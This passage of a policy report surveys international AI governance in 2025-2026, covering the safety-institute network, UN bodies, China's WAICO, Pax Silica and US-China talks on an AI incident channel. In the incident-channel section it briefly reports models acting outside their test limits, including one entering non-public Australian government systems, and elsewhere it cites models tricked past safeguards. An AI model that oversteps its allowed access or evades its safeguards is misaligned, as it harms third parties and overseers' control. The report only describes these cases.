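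The second channel is the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed on in Seoul. It started in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the network's founders as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which was its first chair. China was not a member, although it had its own test centres.

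Members began with joint tests, mainly to find out whether different institutes would get the same result from the same model. The first, in 2024, tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers, and its performance in several languages. It showed that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises tested models' safeguards in ten languages and then examined AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud.

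Open-weight models suited this work because no company had to grant access to a confidential system. Institutes still tested leading models before release individually or in pairs. For example, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlights the removal of "safety". The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that Britain would coordinate the network. The American and British institutes, the network's two most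 experienced members, had already dropped "Safety" from their own names.

The network has been renamed, but its work has changed less. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose a test that suits the question, make results comparable, and draw out the most a model can do. The last point matters for safety because a test that understates a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look harmless.

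Three members also published their own advice. Singapore's institute explained how to test a complete system instead of only the model inside it. Canada's institute favoured openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to first identify which results would change a decision. The network plans to work on AI agents next.

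This is useful technical cooperation, and the United States has stayed in it while refusing to endorse the safety report, which it used to support. Officials do not have to agree about existential risk to cooperate on measuring AI systems, because measurement helps companies that want reliable products as well as governments that fear a disaster. But the guide does not oblige anyone to run a test or to delay a release after a bad result. Membership is also a serious limitation, because neither the network nor the safety report has the full participation of both the United States and China. China helps to review the report but is outside the network.

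### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The theme in Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the programme. Preparatory meetings will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

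Switzerland intends to keep development on the agenda. In La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the minister Albert Rösti says his country wants to emphasise developing countries' participation and link rule-making more closely to science and practical uses of AI.

The August announcement brings back the word "safe", but it does not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm or tests before release. The organisers could still add these topics, because they deliberately left the framework open to respond to new developments. Andrey (2026), a member of the Swiss parliament, argues in the column *Parldigi direkt* that the summit must produce results and not just a group photograph.

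## Competing institutions: the UN, China's organisation and US-led groups

While the AI summits continued, governments set up other bodies with different members. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI and a meeting for all its member states. China founded an organisation in Shanghai, and the United States recruited partners to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Some observers see rival blocs forming, but others see a workable division of labour.

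### The UN's scientific panel

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appointed 39 experts to advise on governing AI. In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on subjects including AI, internet access and data. In it they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set the terms for both bodies in August 2025, in resolution 79/325 (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*).

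The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year the panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It does not cover military AI and cannot inspect laboratories.

The United States opposed the panel, and American diplomats argued that it went beyond the UN's proper role. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Less than two years earlier, the Assembly had adopted an AI resolution led by the United States.

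The panel published its first report in July 2026. As Tanner and colleagues summarise it, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. The panel also linked chatbots' flattery of users to severe mental health problems. It found that poorer countries lack both access to AI and influence over how it develops.

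The UN panel's subjects include human rights, democracy and the environment, so it covers some of what the International AI Safety Report dropped in 2026. This supports the explanation that Bengio and his colleagues gave for narrowing their report. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The two reports agree about many risks, including biological threats and disruption to jobs, but their agreement is weaker confirmation because Bengio helps lead both.

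Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued that the panel's first report "does not establish its independence", in an essay that Tanner and colleagues cite. Dignum had served on Guterres's advisory body, so the criticism did not come only from opponents of UN involvement in AI. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This makes it harder to accuse the panel of campaigning, but its selection of evidence could still be biased. To judge that, readers would need to know how it chose its sources, what outside interests its members have and who could change a draft.

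### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on child safety and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. But Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that the UN's current initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that its members are not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

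The organisers had consulted governments and others for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

A government can put capacity-building first and still care about safety, because a country without specialists cannot test a model or enforce a safety law. But the ranking suggests that safety would have had to compete for attention at the UN even if the United States and China had been on good terms. The other groups' ranking does not measure public opinion, since people who send submissions to the UN are unlikely to be typical.

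The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke in favour of AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe, some specialists considered the meeting the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue's future is uncertain because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. The panel that was meant to inform the Dialogue has a three-year mandate, so it may outlast it.

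### Who joined China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. He warned of an AI "monopoly" and urged other countries to join China in writing inclusive rules, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents the organisation as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

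Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that Guterres attended. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of the month. By November, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

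SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, names the first 37:

| Region | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 16 | China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
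| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

None of the 37 belongs to the G7 or the EU, and India is not among them. Together they have about two-fifths of the world's land and people, although SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate of nearly half. Ten of the original 29 signatories were African, although participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought few African countries had joined.

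### What the agreement requires

WAICO's stated purposes include making AI available to everyone, narrowing the gap between countries and dealing with AI's risks together. It is meant to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, train people, support open-source projects and help members align their rules and technical standards. Like the UN panel, it covers only civilian AI.

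Members take on few duties. Magliveras explains that they must pay an annual contribution and give at least a year's notice before leaving. His article-by-article account of the agreement mentions no duty to test models, report incidents or adopt particular safeguards. China advertises this freedom. Its state television, 央视新闻, reports in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development.

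The agreement therefore has more legal force than a summit declaration but requires little more of its members. It binds them to an institution but leaves them free to decide how to regulate AI. The institution could propose common rules later, and its decisions would need consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of the members present and voting. China has no veto, but it will probably still have plenty of influence because it hosts the headquarters and supplies much of the technology that other members want.

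The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. On 6 November, China became the first country to ratify it. Magliveras thinks the low threshold should let WAICO start early, but warns that its future will be in doubt if few other countries follow.

### What China could gain

American commentators tend to describe WAICO as part of a contest. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards can strengthen its technological lead and give its companies an advantage abroad. Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute in Washington, warns of a "tech trap", where Chinese training, models and infrastructure leave other countries dependent on China. Basu (2026) writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing is shifting its emphasis from infrastructure and technical standards to reshaping the norms and institutions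 of AI governance.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a human-rights group that defends freedom of expression, fears that WAICO will make Chinese ideas about state control of information seem normal, and that members could then promote those ideas in more influential bodies. He made the argument in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from CEIAS, a think tank in Slovakia.

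Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees WAICO less as a rule-making body than as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. China's promises so far support her view. They include AI training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through WAICO's documents.

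The economist Alicia García Herrero, in the same collection, says China wants open-weight models to become the world's default. They are cheap and users can adapt them, but their developers struggle to make money from models anyone can download. The strategy also depends on Beijing continuing to allow their release. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions public reports that the government was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Such restrictions would weaken one of the main attractions of closer ties with China.

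WAICO could also help with safety. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter tests, many countries that use these models would benefit. The agreement permits this but doesn't require it of any member.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The main American-led group, Pax Silica, aims to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, which are metals used in many electronic products. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and its members sign a non-binding declaration. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates.

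Ten more joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Half were Latin American: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. The others were Kazakhstan, the EU and three EU members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands). Taiwan, the leading producer of advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI. The statement attracted nearly as many countries as WAICO, but it did not create an organisation to carry on the work.

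In July the State Department invited applications to fund Pax Silica projects worth between $1 million and $50 million. One planned system would verify where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speed them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the funding was small for the group's ambitions and complained that it had no public plan.

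They also said that many members wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Blablová similarly writes about WAICO that China may look like the more predictable partner when American policy changes quickly. A restriction meant to protect an American advantage can therefore help China recruit partners.

### Which bodies the United States left

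On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the UN system. The White House said they no longer served American interests. Many dealt with climate, development or human rights. None had AI as its main subject, though several worked on it or on closely related matters:

- **The Freedom Online Coalition**, a group of governments that defends human rights on the internet, had issued joint statements on AI.
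- **UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD)** had made AI the subject of its 2025 technology report.
- **The United Nations University** conducts research on AI governance.
- **The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs** supports the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners also discuss AI.
- **The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise** helps countries improve their cyber defences.

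The list left out the OECD, which runs GPAI, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that hosts a yearly AI summit. The United States also stayed in the network of AI safety institutes. The order is therefore better evidence of a general retreat from international bodies than of a decision to stop cooperating on AI. The vote against the UN panel a month later is stronger evidence of such a decision, because it concerned AI directly.

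The US retreat still gives China an opening. India's World, a foreign-policy magazine, quotes Basu as saying that Washington was "rapidly retreating" from setting norms for AI and cyber security. Washington was also withdrawing money from cyber diplomacy. But China proposed WAICO six months before the January order, so the order cannot explain why the organisation exists.

### Countries in several camps

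Membership lists do not divide neatly between the two powers. Several WAICO members also belong to bodies led by Western governments or work with American companies through the UN:

| WAICO member | Also takes part in |
|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica; the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission |
| Kenya | The network of AI safety institutes, as a founding member |
| Brazil, Senegal and Serbia | GPAI |
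| Georgia | The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which it has signed |
| Togo | The AI for Good Global Commission |

The ITU launched another new body, the AI for Good Global Commission, in July 2026. It has about 44 members and brings political leaders together with executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

Kazakhstan is the clearest case, because it can seek chips and investment through Pax Silica and training and open models through WAICO. Southeast Asia is also represented in both groups, with seven members of the regional group ASEAN in WAICO and Singapore in Pax Silica. Dual membership shows that neither group has yet forced all its members to choose. It does not show that the two groups cooperate, because governments that join both may simply be collecting offers from each side.

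### Rival blocs or a distributed system

The main reason to see Pax Silica and WAICO as rival blocs is that China is not in Pax Silica and no major Western democracy has joined WAICO. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes China's ambition to set the rules for AI as its models catch up with American ones. Specialists at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe feared that the two groups would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two sides.

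Yet the groups have different purposes. Pax Silica deals with the supply of materials and equipment, while WAICO is meant mostly to help countries use AI. WAICO is also open to any state, and China founded it without leaving the UN. The rivalry would damage AI governance more if either group required its members to stay out of the other or adopted technical standards incompatible with everyone else's.

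Turbov thinks the many forums work as a system because they have no centre. His main idea is that different rules can serve the same purpose, which is called functional equivalence. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC emphasises approval by human officials before anyone uses a system, while ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures, and the G20 relies on shared principles that each country applies in its own way. Turbov argues that all four allow people to examine, contest and correct AI decisions, so governments can cooperate without adopting identical laws.

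This usefully corrects the idea that different rules must be incompatible, but it claims too much for the example. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system needs a way to appeal, and neither a notice that a machine was involved nor an official's approval of the system a year earlier provides one. ASEAN's guide to AI governance is also voluntary. Whether two rules are equivalent depends on what they let people do in practice, which policy documents alone cannot show.

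Turbov also argues that having many forums makes cooperation resilient, because governments can use another when a political quarrel blocks one. Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), an earlier study of 714 policy documents, argues on practical grounds for cooperating one field at a time instead of first agreeing on broad principles. Turbov suggests health, climate, education, farming and cyber security. In most of these fields, a few willing countries can achieve something useful without waiting for the rest. For example, an African health network can share a good diagnostic tool even if the US and Chinese governments aren't talking to each other.

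The argument is weaker for frontier models, because the United States and China have most of the computing power needed to build them. Dozens of other countries could agree on safety tests and still have no say over the most capable systems. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh favour a framework centred on the UN, partly because they think fragmentation makes it harder to manage risks that cross borders. Experts from Chinese technology companies and European universities contributed to their report, so people in China and Europe can at least work out proposals together.

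Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe doubted that the UN General Assembly could achieve much unless the US and China cooperated on specific problems. They suggested starting with how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, or with reports of AI risks that could threaten the financial system.

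## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have discussed AI directly since 2024, with long interruptions. By late November 2026 they had set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither government had accepted a limit on the models its companies may build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another session.

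The two leaders got further in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement provided for no inspections and covered only one decision, which neither country was known to want to hand to a machine. It therefore required little of either government, but later negotiators could at least start from wording both had published.

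The Geneva talks never had a second session. Biden left office in January 2025, and Donald Trump spent much of that year in a trade war with China, until he and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October. The change of president and the tariffs explain much of why the talks did not resume, so the lack of a second session is weak evidence that rivalry over AI stopped them.

### Beijing, May 2026

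Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. AI had become a more urgent issue the month before, when Anthropic released Mythos, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations only. The two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed at the summit. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, China announced a dialogue on AI without giving a date, and the United States made no similar announcement.

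Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, instead referred to a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that he expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks.

The summit's main practical results were a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the Board of Trade's focus on "non-sensitive goods" appears to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls from its discussions. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had still signed nothing on AI four months after the summit.

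### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Chinese officials discussed AI again on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had met in Geneva two years earlier. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

Trump then played down the summit. On 24 September he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi used the White House meeting to urge safeguards to keep AI under human control.

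The leaders ended the summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the White House then published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's foreign ministry confirmed both. It also announced a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

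The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. China's foreign ministry kept calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters only if it affects which systems the talks cover. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, while many of the incidents that worry officials involve models already in use.

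### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had not listed either subject. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange by 17 November.

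It is unclear whether the dialogue met on schedule. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the governments may count that as the promised exchange. But their meeting lasted about an hour, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) lists trade, drugs, fraud, migration and Taiwan among the other subjects. That left too little time to compare methods of testing models, and neither government's account of the day mentions a separate session of specialists.

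After the meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase could cover anything from a promise to take each other's calls to a ban on releasing dangerous models.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reproduces both statements.

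The broader version of the rule, which requires humans to take part in any military decision, would bar both countries from using drones that choose their own targets. Under the narrower version, which covers only the launch of major operations, a commander could order an attack and let the drones choose whom to kill. The narrower version would require little change from the Pentagon, whose policy on autonomous weapons already calls for human judgement, but it would still go beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

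But Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no military agreement, only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Until China confirms the agreement, the best evidence for it is one American official's description on television.

### How an incident channel would work

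The incident channel is the most practical idea from the talks, because an AI system can now do something abroad that nobody ordered and that looks like an attack. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but Chinese officials who found an American model inside one of their ministries might well assume that the US government had sent it.

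China might have to send such a warning too. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch lists several models that acted outside the intended limits of their tests in 2026, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

For one country to warn the other, the company would first have to notice the problem and tell its own government, which would decide whether it was serious enough to report. An official would then contact the other country, describe what the system was doing and say that it was unintended. The other government would compare this with what its own experts could see, and both governments would try to stop the system before anyone retaliated. The first step is a weak point in the United States because the federal arrangements that Trump made with developers in 2026 are voluntary, so Washington might never learn of an incident and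 so could not warn Beijing about it.

Public statements do not explain how the rest of the process would work. Bessent has said that either side should be able to report a "serious incident" quickly, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain. A low threshold would require governments to reveal many embarrassing failures, while with a high one, a warning may come too late. A 2024 Lawfare article imagines an American military drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and a powerful civilian system in a third country starting to behave strangely. A channel limited to the two countries' commercial models would miss both incidents, since the first involves a military system and the second a system from another country.

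Neither government has announced who would staff the channel. The Treasury has led the talks for the United States, but it does not test AI models, and the government's testing centre is small and has an acting director. Whoever takes the call would need quick access at any hour to people who understand the model, and enough authority to reach senior officials.

Earlier hotlines show how much such details matter:

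| | Washington and Moscow, 1963 to 1987 | US-China defence telephone link, 2008 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a message** | From 1971, a possible accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation, among other events | Either side asks for a call | A "serious incident", not publicly defined |
| **Who staffs it** | Operators on duty day and night | The two defence ministries | Not announced |
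| **What follows** | The country responsible for the weapon must try to make it harmless | No fixed duty | Not announced |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first direct communications link in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1971 they agreed on some of the events that each had to report and on what the responsible country had to do next. Washington and Beijing have announced a similar link, but without such rules. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a technical failure could still look like an attack.

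A hotline also fails if nobody answers it. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing, even though the two presidents already had a hotline. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

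In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren therefore recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Officials who already know each other are more likely to pick up the phone and believe what they hear. But China suspended the maritime meetings from 2022 to 2024 over a senior American politician's visit to Taiwan, so even a narrow and useful arrangement may not survive an unrelated dispute.

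A government could deliberately use an AI model to hack a rival and then report the hack as an accident. The rival would want technical evidence before believing the report, but that evidence might reveal what the model can do or how its developer failed to contain it. Nuclear hotlines had this problem to a lesser degree. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

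### Chips and the security dilemma

Much of the mistrust fits Jervis's security dilemma. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American officials said the chips could help China modernise its armed forces and carry out surveillance. Chinese officials saw the restrictions as an attempt to hold back their country's development. The same chip can train a medical model or a model for cyberattacks, so neither side can easily prove its purposes are harmless.

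Beijing is now suspicious even of American offers to sell it chips. Washington has licensed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that is a generation behind the company's best. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Beijing held up purchases while officials argued over whether buying the chips would make China more dependent on American technology. Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, but security officials wanted the H200 to be at most a stopgap. In November Bessent said that Chinese orders were still scarce.

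Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent advanced chips. This closes an obvious gap if the aim is to limit China's access to computing power. A Chinese official preparing for talks on shared risks probably saw it as a sign of what the United States really wanted.

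Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, thinks both governments have overused their control of supply chains. The United States restricts chip exports, and China restricts exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. He argues that each new control invites retaliation and gives neither country stable leverage.

The dilemma took a less familiar form when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model so that selected organisations could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. According to Lee, Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for keeping technology from them. They then began to worry that American companies would hold powerful cyber tools while China's telecoms and transport systems stayed exposed. Chinese officials thus saw Anthropic's precaution as a threat, but it also gave them a reason to want talks about misuse and crisis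 communication. Triolo suggests that Washington at least consider giving China access for defensive purposes, though American officials would have to trust that nobody would use the tool to attack.

The security dilemma explains only part of the conflict, because it assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. Trump wrote before the September summit that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in a post that Welch quotes. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Chinese officials who conclude that the United States wants to stay ahead are right. Better communication can prevent false alarms, but it can't settle the competition for the lead, because only one country can hold it.

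### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means sending many questions to a strong model and training a weaker one to imitate its answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese developers who distil American models without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

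Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a memo before the Beijing summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). In September, according to The Next Web, three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

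Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to a November Reuters report. The technique is standard, but that does not answer the complaint about false accounts. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

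If a company with fewer chips can learn from an American model's answers through distillation, chip controls achieve less, and Washington has more reason to restrict access to the models as well. Such restrictions would also shut out Chinese researchers who want to study the models' safety. Distillation fits the security dilemma less well than Mythos does, because someone who opens thousands of false accounts is knowingly breaking a rule. Distillation probably also makes American officials more reluctant to share technical details in a safety dialogue.

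China has made accusations too. According to CSIS, Trump said after the Beijing summit that when he raised cyberattacks with Xi, Xi talked about American attacks on China. In Shenzhen, Xi criticised trade protectionism. In these accounts, each government presents its own measures as a response to the other's actions.

### What each government has committed to

Trump and Xi differ more in what they say about AI than in what they have committed to. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation and human control. Kratsios had already written in September that the new dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as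 also rejecting any "globalist scheme of control".

The public record of their commitments is much less lopsided:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of good practice | Not listed in the public summary |
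| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump says both leaders favour them | Not in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says both leaders agreed | Not in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
| Limits on building or releasing models | None | None |

The American side proposed the alert system and put testing on the agenda, even though President Trump says he opposes strong regulation. Xi's call for coordination has so far required little of China. China regulates chatbots at home and has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, but it has not offered the United States a limit on its frontier models or a way to verify one. Trump has not tested Xi's sincerity by proposing a limit for both countries, although several American AI executives have called for slower development.

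### How analysts judge the talks

Few analysts expected much from the talks. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers. Welch also expected little, since earlier talks between the two countries had mostly led to frustration, but he argued that the September summit could lay a foundation for later work. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that contacts between the two countries' officials and armed forces could make the relationship less dependent on their leaders. According to a more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the May summit made the dialogue on AI more pragmatic.

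The results so far fit the sceptics' view better. After three summits in a year, the two governments have not published a definition of an incident, a list of the officials responsible or a shared text on military AI. They made more progress on trade, including a framework for cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

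An incident channel may still be worth having between governments that distrust each other. Both only have to prefer avoiding a war started by a software failure, whether the wider race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Neither has to believe that the other is testing its models carefully, and neither has to slow down, so the channel would do little to stop either country from cutting safety work to get ahead.

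Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If their officials published the threshold for an alert and named the offices that would send and receive one, both sides could rehearse using the channel before they needed it.

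## What fragmented cooperation puts at risk

The planned incident channel would connect Washington and Beijing, but a failure in an AI laboratory can also harm companies and countries that neither government represents. They depend on a patchwork of laws, institutes and voluntary disclosures. Critics of this fragmentation warn of six kinds of harm, some of which have already begun:

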